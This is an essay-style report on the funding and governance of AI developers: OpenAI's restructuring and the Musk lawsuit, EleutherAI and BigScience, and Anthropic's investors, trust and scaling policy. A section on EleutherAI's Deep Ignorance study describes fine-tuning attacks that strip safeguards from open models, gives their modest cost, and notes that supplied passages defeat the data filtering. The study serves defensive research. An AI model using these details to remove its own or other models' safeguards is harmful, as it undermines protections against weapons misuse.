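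The foundation gave up its claim to everything above the old caps. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, cites an estimate by the financial columnist Matt Levine that the caps would have limited other owners to about $272 billion in total. On a simplified calculation that treats OpenAI's whole value as one payout, ignores the warrant and assumes no further changes to the caps, the foundation's share compares as follows:

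| Value of OpenAI | Foundation's share under the caps | A 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | nothing | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $852 billion | $580 billion | $222 billion |
| $30.9 trillion | $30.6 trillion | $8.0 trillion |

The foundation does better with shares than under the original caps if OpenAI is worth less than about $368 billion, and much worse if it is worth far more. Investors valued it at $852 billion in 2026. The highest figure is highly speculative and comes from an economist's assumptions about the value of AGI, which Mowshowitz quotes. But the caps were meant for that kind of outcome, so that if AGI produced enormous wealth, most of OpenAI's share of it would go to a charity.

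The foundation could also sell shares more easily than a claim on distant profits, which could help it pay for grants sooner. But shares give it a new reason to want a high share price, including when a delay is needed for safety.

Microsoft's terms also changed. Transformer reports that an independent expert panel must now verify any claim by OpenAI to have built AGI, but that it is unclear what definition the panel will use. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply computing power, which left OpenAI freer to use other suppliers, but OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI can pay that bill only if its revenue or fundraising keeps growing.

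The foundation has more control than it would have had under the 2024 plan. Stokel-Walker describes a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general under which the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the corporation. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can stop a release, even when a model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

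However, many people sit on the boards of both the foundation and the corporation. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law specialist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, considers the settlement stronger than earlier proposals but thinks these directors will find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the corporation's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Kolter and Christiano are somewhat removed from the business and can make sure objections are heard, but they are too few to outvote the other directors.

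In practice, the chief executive makes the first decision on a release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough. The committee can overrule that decision, but if it does nothing, an approved release goes ahead. This reverses the default in the bylaws that Altman outlined in 2015, which would have blocked a dangerous release unless the board acted to allow it.

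In late 2025, the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever stopped a release or demanded changes to one. He declined to answer, citing confidentiality. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 show that the company can stop work after a serious incident, but not that the committee required the pauses.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move away from its nonprofit origins. His November complaint included 26 claims, two of which went to trial. One was that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by misusing money given for a specific charitable purpose, and the other was that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted up to $134 billion paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a return to nonprofit status.

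In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the restructuring before trial. She called it "a toss-up" whether the donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she offered an early trial, because an unlawful conversion could harm the public.

The evidence about Musk's intentions was mixed. OpenAI could point to his attempt in 2017 to create a for-profit company with himself in charge. Notes of a call that September, which OpenAI published in a reply to his court filings, show him looking for a corporate structure that would still be "essentially" philanthropic. The notes support both OpenAI's claim that he accepted a for-profit company and his claim that he expected it to serve a charitable purpose. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported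 that Musk's lawyers used Altman's 2023 dismissal at the trial to argue that even OpenAI's board hadn't trusted him.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Musk said he had understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI argued that he should have known much earlier. It had sent him an advance copy of the capped-profit announcement in 2019, and he asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the company.

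The jurors never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose or whether Microsoft had helped it do so, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict therefore offers little guidance on how far a nonprofit can go in bringing in investors. It suggests that donors who object have to act early, perhaps before they can tell how a new structure will work. The two attorneys general got more from OpenAI in negotiations than its largest known early donor got in court, because they could block a deal that OpenAI needed to complete by a deadline.

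Musk said he would appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary that follows the case to August, explains that he first needed either the whole lawsuit to end or a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. The judge had not granted a separate judgment by then. She had appointed a mediator for the rest of the dispute, which includes OpenAI's counterclaims and Musk's allegation that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition, partly by limiting investors' freedom to fund rivals. She has expressed doubts about the competition claims because AI companies compete so fiercely.

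Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas over its deal to build ChatGPT into Apple's iPhones. A jury trial is due to begin on 15 March 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). That case is about access to customers and won't decide whether OpenAI was entitled to change its structure.

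## EleutherAI and BigScience: volunteers with donated computing power

In July 2020, a year after Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, a group of volunteers with no budget set out to build a free copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's newest language model. They called themselves EleutherAI and met on Discord, a chat service. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), an account by five members of how the group worked, describes most of the early members as programmers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. A larger collaboration, BigScience, later built a model of GPT-3's size on a French public supercomputer. Neither project had investors, and both gave their models away.

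### Free chips from Google and CoreWeave

Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, already had free access to Google's TPU Research Cloud, which lends researchers Google's own AI chips. Google probably benefits too, since few outsiders would otherwise learn to program these chips. Leahy had built a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 but held it back after people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, OpenCog's early sponsor, persuaded him that releasing it would set a bad precedent. A year later he was helping to build a public GPT-3, though the members didn't expect to get very far, as EleutherAI (2021) recalled in a jokey history of its first year.

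In January 2021, EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, would supply enough of them to train a model of GPT-3's size. In return, EleutherAI would thank CoreWeave prominently, make a smaller version of the model that was cheaper to run, and publish the weights. Neither side would pay the other. EleutherAI said that CoreWeave supported open-source code and wanted to break Microsoft's monopoly.

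CoreWeave also stood to gain business from helping. EleutherAI did not plan to sell access to its model and expected CoreWeave and others to set up services for users, according to VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*. In February 2022, people could use the group's largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, on a service run by CoreWeave and a partner a week before EleutherAI published the weights.

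The donated computing power was large for a chat group but small by industry standards. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they trained the model on 96 GPUs for 1,830 hours, or about 76 days, and used the equivalent of another 920 hours for tests and trial runs. The total was 264,000 GPU-hours, which would have cost about $530,000 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. By comparison, Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI was $1 billion.

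CoreWeave's terms, as EleutherAI described them, included no deadline and nothing about safety. CoreWeave affected the project most when a worldwide GPU shortage delayed its cluster for months. The volunteers weren't paying customers and could only wait for the hardware. In the meantime, they trained a smaller model on Google's chips.

### How the volunteers divided the work

EleutherAI had no formal membership. Anyone could join its Discord server and read almost everything on it. Someone with an idea usually tried it alone, recruited others if it looked promising, and then asked for a share of the group's computing power. By the time of GPT-NeoX-20B, the group had some structure. Sid Black was the lead developer, and Stella Biderman was the lead scientist and project manager. Five people built the training software, and four worked on what the model meant for alignment, the problem of getting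 AI systems to act as people intend.

The group published its first major release, the Pile, on New Year's Day 2021. It was a collection of more than 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data, so members had spent months gathering their own.

No one at EleutherAI was specifically responsible for vetoing decisions. The group later recalled that members began the main training run of GPT-NeoX-20B after some final checks because no one objected. They had forgotten to plan for storage, so someone had to move files by hand before the disks filled up. More than once, everybody forgot and the run crashed.

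The volunteers also put themselves under deadline pressure. To motivate themselves, they announced the release date a week ahead, and then had to rush the writing, testing and analysis. Because of a software bug, their announcement understated the model's scores, which they corrected in the paper. This kind of pressure doesn't always come from investors or rivals. EleutherAI had no investors but still rushed its work, although much less was at stake than when OpenAI rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o to meet a launch date.

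### How far behind the companies were they?

| Model | Developer | Available from | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI (paid access) | June 2020 | 175 billion |
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | March 2021 | 2.7 billion |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 2022 | 176 billion |

EleutherAI never caught up with the biggest companies in model size. GPT-NeoX-20B came out 20 months after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 and was about a ninth as large. By then, those companies had trained models with more than 500 billion parameters. Black and colleagues ranked their model thirteenth in size among dense models, which use all their parameters for every word. But it was the largest dense model that anyone could download.

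The gap in test scores was smaller on some tasks. GPT-NeoX-20B correctly supplied the last word of a passage 72% of the time, compared with 75% for the largest GPT-3 model. On trivia questions, the scores were 26% and 41%. EleutherAI couldn't afford to run all its tests on GPT-3 because OpenAI charged for access.

GPT-J came out roughly a year after OpenAI put GPT-3 on sale, and it performed about as well as the GPT-3 version closest to it in size. The volunteers could therefore reproduce the method fairly quickly. But they lacked hardware, and Sutskever had told Musk in 2017 that OpenAI did too.

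### The argument for releasing models

Many people asked whether a group that worried about AI risk should be doing this. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* gives three reasons for releasing one. First, some safety research, especially on how models work internally, requires access to the model itself, and some abilities appear only in large models. Companies keep theirs private, so researchers without much money can't do this work. Second, EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that a simple design would work if someone paid to make it big enough. Any well-funded group could then copy it. Third, it argued that keeping language models private would not stop troll farms from spreading disinformation, and that society would do better to study the attacks and build defences.

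EleutherAI did rule out releasing a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do. That is about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, so the example did not help with any decision the group was likely to face. The group's more useful reasoning was that GPT-3 had been in use for a while without a catastrophe, so another model of that size was unlikely to cause one.

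This is a decent argument for staying behind the frontier, but it doesn't account for the fact that OpenAI could watch how customers used GPT-3 and cut them off, while EleutherAI could do neither once people had copies of its model's weights.

EleutherAI's members showed how hard it is to foresee what people will do with a published model. In July 2021, OpenAI released some image-generating models because, by EleutherAI's account, they could produce only a fixed set of subjects. Six days later, a member known as RiversHaveWings combined them with CLIP, an OpenAI program that matches pictures to text, to make pictures from written descriptions. The result was mostly useful to artists, but OpenAI had misjudged what people could do with its models and could no longer withdraw them.

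### Did EleutherAI speed others up?

Black and colleagues accepted that their release might speed up AI development. They thought the effect would be small because the organisations pushing hardest already had better models, and the most valuable information, that making language models bigger works, was already public. They added that this argument depended on the circumstances and that other developers should not treat it as a general justification for publishing.

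They were probably right about the leaders. The argument is weaker for companies slightly behind them, which may lack data or experienced staff. Black and colleagues mention in a footnote that the Israeli company AI21 Labs trained its commercial model Jurassic-1 on the Pile. Jurassic-1 was larger than anything EleutherAI built. This kind of help to competitors is a risk in the race model, though few people would think of a dataset as dangerous. EleutherAI also trained people whom companies then hired. Ben Wang, who led the work on GPT-J, went to OpenAI to work on language models.

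Some people who worried about acceleration did not oppose the release. In *How harmful are improvements in AI*, a LessWrong discussion, an EleutherAI member said the best outcome would be new alignment techniques that still worked on superhuman systems. The person questioning the group's approach agreed that an open model helped safety research.

By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was tied for sixth largest among freely available language models, and the largest was the size of GPT-3. If EleutherAI had held its model back, outsiders would have had a better one within a year. That makes the release look less harmful, but it also makes it less beneficial, since safety researchers would have had a large model by then too.

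### Why spare-time work stopped being enough

After February 2022, so little happened at EleutherAI that members sometimes wondered whether it was over. Volunteers had always drifted away from projects or delivered work late, but now the leaders were leaving too. Leahy and Black left to run Conjecture, a venture-backed company, and Leo Gao joined OpenAI to do alignment research. Stability AI, a startup that makes image generators, hired most of the people who worked on images. Members wanted to be where the activity was, so each departure encouraged others to leave.

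Leahy and others had found that people won't do boring work unless someone pays them. OpenCog had the same trouble with its unfinished code. Secrets were also hard to keep on an open chat server. Phang and colleagues said they thought carefully about releasing major models, but could not check every public conversation for dangerous ideas and had to rely on members' good sense. Conjecture could at least require its employees not to share such ideas.

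Biderman also thought it was a problem that EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing. She turned down offers from language model companies and spent the summer of 2022 planning a nonprofit institute, with support from Stability AI.

The EleutherAI Institute opened in early 2023. By then, more than twenty regular contributors were doing research full-time. EleutherAI said its main obstacle had been that most people can't do cutting-edge research on top of a 40-hour job. Biderman ran the institute with Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit, and Leahy joined its board. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists its backers as Stability AI, CoreWeave, Lambda (another GPU cloud company), the model-hosting site Hugging Face, the design company Canva and former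 GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman.

Several of these companies make money when people run open models instead of buying access from OpenAI. This gave them a reason to prefer research that makes open models look useful and safe, though they had no shares in the institute and no obvious reason to hurry it. A philanthropist worried about open models might have asked for different work.

EleutherAI had trained large models because researchers couldn't get them elsewhere. Once other groups were releasing bigger ones, it turned to studying how models work, and it didn't use its new funding to compete on size again. A company that had promised investors growth could hardly have decided that its main product was no longer needed.

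### Pythia

In December 2022, EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of language models ranging from 19 million to 13 billion parameters. Biderman and her colleagues designed it to study how models change during training and how those changes depend on size. Researchers could use it to find out, for example, when a model memorises a passage or picks up a social bias.

Within a week, two papers had cited Pythia and a dozen people had written to the group about it. Earlier that year, EleutherAI had offered partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B to anyone who asked, but received no serious requests. Publishing a model evidently doesn't guarantee that outsiders will examine it. Pythia's smaller models were cheaper to run, and the family suited questions that researchers were already asking.

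### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

EleutherAI's most direct answer to the problem of irreversible release was *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, August 2025), which examined whether a developer could make an open model safer by keeping dangerous text out of its training data. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, and anyone with the weights can remove them by fine-tuning, which means briefly training the model further on chosen text. Existing safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The researchers hoped that dangerous knowledge would be harder to add to a model that had never learned it.

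The experiment worked as follows:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology that could be relevant to weapons. The researchers flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms.
2. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the main training set. In the milder version, a small program reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back.
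3. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with the same design as one of the Pythia models. Some learned from filtered text and one from unfiltered text.
4. They tested the models on questions about biology that stand in for weapons knowledge without being dangerous themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess without reading them.
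5. They then attacked the models, including by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, in which a model scores each answer separately. Their general abilities did not noticeably decline. The effect of filtering lasted through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, more than ten times as many as the best existing safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid one of those safeguards but did not affect the filtered models. The reviewing program used less than 1% of the computing power that training did, so the extra computing power is not a good reason to skip filtering.

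The method has a large gap, because a filtered model could still answer from the relevant passage when the researchers gave it one. A model connected to a search engine might therefore find what its developers had removed. Adding a safeguard after training helped, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

Resisting 10,000 steps is also a modest achievement because the attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, as O'Brien and colleagues point out. They think an attacker would have more trouble finding good text to train on, since the documents and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make. That cost is more likely to stop an amateur than a government.

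The models were small and weak for 2025, so the results may not carry over to better ones. Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text got models that were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge comes from a few documents, while a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests does not. If so, filtering could make it harder for someone to get help with a weapon but would do little to stop a model from pursuing aims its developers never intended.

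Several leading companies had said by then that they filter their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked. EleutherAI published its code and models, so others can check the method and improve on it. It withheld the text that the filter had removed, a sensible exception to its habit of publishing almost everything.

The project's funding had also changed by the time of the study. CoreWeave still donated GPUs, but seven of the ten authors listed an affiliation with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the team ran its attacks on a public British computing cluster. This fits the economic models' prediction about who pays for research on rare, severe dangers. EleutherAI now lists the safety of open-weight models as one of its research programmes, alongside interpretability and evaluation. People have downloaded its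 models more than 100 million times.

### BigScience: a public supercomputer and written rules

BigScience began with a grant of computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer from GENCI, the French agency for public supercomputing. Hugging Face and language researchers in France started the project and then opened it to people elsewhere. Over 1,200 people registered, according to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the resulting model. They split into working groups on topics such as data, engineering and evaluation.

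BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, whose size EleutherAI had aimed for and never reached. BigScience had a grant of time on an existing supercomputer, while EleutherAI had to wait for CoreWeave to build a cluster during a shortage. BigScience's founders also included a company and professional researchers, some of whom could presumably work on it during office hours. The two projects weren't really rivals, since Biderman and other EleutherAI members joined BigScience and met people there who later worked on EleutherAI's own projects.

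BigScience was more formal than EleutherAI. Its participants wrote an ethical charter together and used it, along with research on the laws of countries outside the United States, to guide their choices. They released BLOOM under the OpenRAIL-M licence, which lets people use and change the model but prohibits certain harmful uses. EleutherAI had no comparable charter, and it released GPT-NeoX-20B under a permissive licence.

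The rules probably had some effect on the data. The organisers deliberately chose which languages to include, instead of taking whatever was most common on the web. *BigScience* (2022), a case study of the project, connects such choices with concern for the people whose words were in the data. But the project attracted researchers who already wanted a multilingual model. They might have made many of the same choices without a charter, and there is no version of the project without one to compare.

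The charter could have much less influence on the biggest decision, which was whether to release a model at all. BigScience's stated goal was to release a large language model to the public, and it had the computing grant before the work began. A working group could change what went into the model, but if it had concluded that nobody should release one, BigScience would have had to abandon the project.

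BigScience's rules also addressed different risks from those that worried EleutherAI. Phang and colleagues, who were comparing BigScience with their own group, saw little or no work at BigScience on alignment or on AI as a threat to human survival. EleutherAI discussed those dangers constantly but had no written procedure for acting on them.

BLOOM's licence could deter a company that cares about its reputation or might be sued, but it does little to deter an anonymous user with a copy of the weights. Filtering the training data works better against such a user, because it limits what the copy can do even if the user ignores the licence.

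## Anthropic as a private company: chosen investors and a supervising trust

Like EleutherAI, Anthropic's founders wanted to do safety research on the largest models, but they planned to build those models themselves and keep them private. That would take far more computing power than anyone was likely to donate. All seven founders had worked at OpenAI, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written most of its charter, Time reported in 2024. They set up Anthropic in early 2021 as a public benefit corporation and raised their first money largely from people who shared their worries about AI. In 2023 they created a trust that would eventually choose most of the directors.

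### Money from people worried about AI

Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who had also owned a small part of DeepMind, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The other backers included Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research (Anthropic, 2021). Amodei said he expected to concentrate on research at first, so investors had little reason to expect a product soon.

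The next round, in April 2022, was much larger, at $580 million. It was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI risk seriously. Anthropic also listed two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, as investors. FTX and its sister trading firm supplied about $500 million, roughly 71% of everything Anthropic raised in the two rounds.

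FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Anthropic kept the money, but it had lost the backer most able to pay for the next round. In 2024, the administrators of the bankrupt exchange sold its Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. The largest buyer belonged to an Abu Dhabi state investment fund. A company can choose its first investors for their views, but it may have little say over who owns the shares later. Amodei has reportedly said that he noticed warning signs about Bankman-Fried, kept him off the board and sold him non-voting shares. If so, the buyers of FTX's shares did not get votes with them.

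### An investor who refused

Anthropic also invited people from online communities that discuss AI risk to invest. One of them later wrote that he declined to invest in an early round, which he said valued the company at $1 billion, because he feared adding to the danger from AI. He didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were careful enough. He had been worried by a private document of Amodei's about how far computing power alone might take AI. He also suspected that Anthropic invited people like him partly because their money would look like an endorsement.

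Others replied that his investment would have been too small to matter, and that he could have invested and still criticised the company in public. The point about size is reasonable for one small investor but much weaker for Tallinn or Bankman-Fried, whose money may have decided whether Anthropic could train large models at all in 2022. Tallinn himself was torn, and said in 2023 that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that it also meant proliferation.

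The race model supports the man who refused. If *µ* is 2, enmity is 1 and no team knows anyone's ability, two teams both choose full safety. Adding a third team lowers everyone's safety level to two thirds and raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%. Anthropic's founders could answer that this calculation treats all teams as equally willing to cut corners, whereas the founders left OpenAI to be more careful. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a careful newcomer stays careful once it has rivals, and partly about whether it makes the others less careful.

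### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude, its language model, in the spring of 2022. It used the model for safety research and did not release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic began selling access to Claude on 14 March 2023.

The company explained that month that it had delayed the release because it tried not to speed up progress in AI, and was therefore careful about demonstrating new abilities as well as publishing its methods. A public chatbot would have shown every competitor what was possible. After ChatGPT came out, Claude was no longer so far ahead of what people could already use, so releasing it would reveal less to competitors.

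The delay probably cost Anthropic a great deal. Brian Israel, its general counsel, told Time that there is "a very clear economic advantage" to having the best model on the market for longer. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in about two months, while Anthropic built its business mainly on sales to companies. But any figure for the loss is guesswork. Anthropic had about 40 staff when it announced its 2022 round, and it would have needed some months to turn a research model into a product that millions of people could use. No one knows whether the public would have taken to an early Claude as it did to ChatGPT.

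Outsiders also learned of the decision only afterward. Anthropic's explanation fits what it did, but the company had no public deadline in 2022, and a young company with an unfinished product might have waited anyway.

Anthropic's investors clearly didn't prevent the delay. The company had just raised $580 million from people who expected research, so it didn't need to earn money quickly. This is decent evidence that patient backers make it easier to wait, but weak evidence that they cause it, because Google was also holding back chatbots that year with a completely different source of money. Google opened Bard to the public a week after Anthropic released Claude. Both companies waited while nobody else had a popular chatbot and released theirs within four months of ChatGPT, which suggests that a rival affected the timing more than investors did.

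By April 2023, Anthropic was describing its plans differently. According to TechCrunch, it told potential investors that it wanted to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a much more powerful model, and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Investors who believe this would see a year's delay as a reason not to invest.

### How the investors changed

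The people who led Anthropic's later rounds were mostly professional investors:

| Date | Sum | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $124 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| April 2022 | $580 million | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| May 2023 | $450 million | Spark Capital |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | ICONIQ |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | GIC and Coatue |

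By June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. The two rounds from 2021 and 2022 supplied about 0.5% of that. Unlike Bankman-Fried, the venture firm Spark Capital got a board seat when it invested. Yasmin Razavi, one of its partners, took the seat, as Anthropic announced at the time.

Anthropic's founders were still free to turn investors away, and by 2026 they had plenty to choose from. But few people have tens of billions of dollars to invest, and even fewer would accept a poor return for the sake of safety. A company that needs that much money can't keep relying on the small group of rich people who worry about AI risk.

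### A trust to choose the directors

Israel said Anthropic's legal form gave the board "a flexibility, not a mandate" and that he knew of no way for the public to sue a board that neglected the mission. The choice of directors therefore mattered a lot. In 2023, the founders set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose most of them.

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, five trustees with no financial stake in the company would hold a special Class T stock, which Anthropic created when it completed its May 2023 funding round. The stock let them elect and remove some of the directors, and their share of the board would rise as Anthropic passed fundraising milestones. Time, which saw the company's incorporation documents, reported that the trustees could elect one of five directors in May 2024, two from that July and three from November. Voting shareholders would elect the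 rest.

Anthropic's executives picked the first trustees for their knowledge of AI safety, national security and social enterprise. These trustees included Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trustees would choose their own successors. This should make the trust more independent as the executives' choices leave, but it could become less independent if trustees tend to choose people the company likes.

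The trustees cannot stop a release. They receive advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company or its business, but their main power is over who sits on the board. If they thought a model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them, and the model could easily have been released by then. This power would be more useful against a board that had neglected safety for a year.

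This was partly deliberate. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers spent the weekend asking Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he said it couldn't. Amodei later said that Anthropic's checks and balances made such a crisis much harder. A company whose board can't suddenly revolt may well be better run, and investors will certainly be more comfortable with it, but it may also be slower to act in an emergency.

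### Could the shareholders overrule the trust?

The trust's designers left several ways to change it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) lists them:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trustees had the right to elect a majority of the board.
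- A supermajority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

The rule that let shareholders weaken or abolish the trust was a failsafe, because nobody had tried this kind of trust at a company like Anthropic and the trustees might turn out to be incompetent or unreasonable. But shareholders could also use the rule against the trust just when it was working as intended.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, focused its criticism on this. Anthropic had not published the size of the supermajority, so outsiders could not tell whether it would take nearly all the shareholders or only a few large ones. The company, and groups of shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough, could also enforce the trust agreement, and the essay asked what this meant in practice. It argued that Anthropic had not shown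 that the trust could do anything the shareholders disliked.

Amazon and Google have no votes, which largely answers some readers' worry that the two might together own enough shares to reach the supermajority needed to abolish the trust. But it also means that the owners of a smaller part of the company could abolish it. For example, if investors without votes own 25% of the shares, and abolishing the trust takes three quarters of the voting shares, the owners of about 56% of the company could do it. Much of that voting stock would belong to the founders and employees, so the trust's survival would depend heavily on them.

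The trustees' early record doesn't make clear how much power they have. Christiano left the trust before taking a government job in April 2024, and his seat was still empty in late May. The trustees elected their first director that month, Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent. At about the same time, Luke Muehlhauser, the former director of the Singularity Institute, left Anthropic's board. The trustees elected their second director, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, only in May 2025, ten months after they were due to gain the right to a second seat. If they had thought the company was becoming reckless, they could have moved faster. They may have been satisfied with it, had trouble finding good candidates, or been reluctant to use their power.

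Kreps and Hastings know how to run large companies, but neither is known for work on AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee in 2026 fits that description. Weiss adds that outsiders who care about the public interest can still make poor decisions, because they know less than the founders about the technology and its dangers. Even a director with no money at stake may fail to notice a risk. It would probably help to have at least a few trustees and directors who can interpret the test results themselves.

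### What Amazon and Google got for their money

Google had invested about $300 million in Anthropic by February 2023. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion, and by the middle of 2024 the two companies had together invested about $6 billion. Neither got ordinary voting power. According to court documents from early 2025, Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could own at most 15%, and had no votes or board seat. Amazon can own at most 12% and has no votes, no board seat and no right to send a board observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

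On paper, then, a small venture fund with voting stock has more say in who runs Anthropic than Amazon does. But Amazon and Google also supply the chips on which Anthropic trains its models and the cloud services through which it sells them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gives these figures from the company's October 2026 prospectus:

| Cloud company | Least that Anthropic must spend | Until |
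|---|---|---|
| Google | $114.5 billion | 2033 |
| Amazon | $110 billion | 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | not given |

Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the computing power. It can cancel the Amazon agreement only if Amazon seriously breaches it. The Google and Amazon contracts alone average about $27 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. If Anthropic stopped selling its best model for six months, it would still owe the same payments while earning less.

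Sales of Claude through the three cloud companies made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in that half-year, up from 11% in 2023. In the prospectus, Anthropic describes these companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors" and warns that they can see its prices and could favour their own models.

Some of the funding also depends on growth. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion, paid in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches targets for computing capacity. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Venture capitalists ordinarily stage funding this way, though on a much smaller scale, and an investor doesn't need voting rights to do it. None of the known conditions concerns safety, and a long pause would make both kinds of target harder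 to reach.

Anthropic is still less dependent on any one supplier than OpenAI was on Microsoft in 2023. It uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and the big cloud companies compete for its business. It also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. Amazon or Google could hurt Anthropic by withdrawing, but would lose a huge customer and reduce the value of its Anthropic shares.

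Google owns part of Anthropic, a direct competitor to Google DeepMind. In the race model, this should slightly lower Google's enmity towards Anthropic, since Google would share in Anthropic's success. The stake doesn't give Anthropic the same reason to care about Google's success, and a minority stake aligns the two companies' interests much less than a merger would.

### The promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety policy from a major AI company. It worked roughly as follows:

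1. Anthropic assigned its models to AI Safety Levels, an idea it took from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Its models at the time were at level 2.
2. It tested new models for signs that they were approaching the next level. A level 3 model would, for instance, make it substantially easier to cause a catastrophe with a biological weapon.
3. Each level came with its own safeguards against theft and misuse, which Anthropic had to have in place before it could train or release such a model.
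4. If a model's abilities got ahead of the safeguards, Anthropic would pause training until it had caught up.

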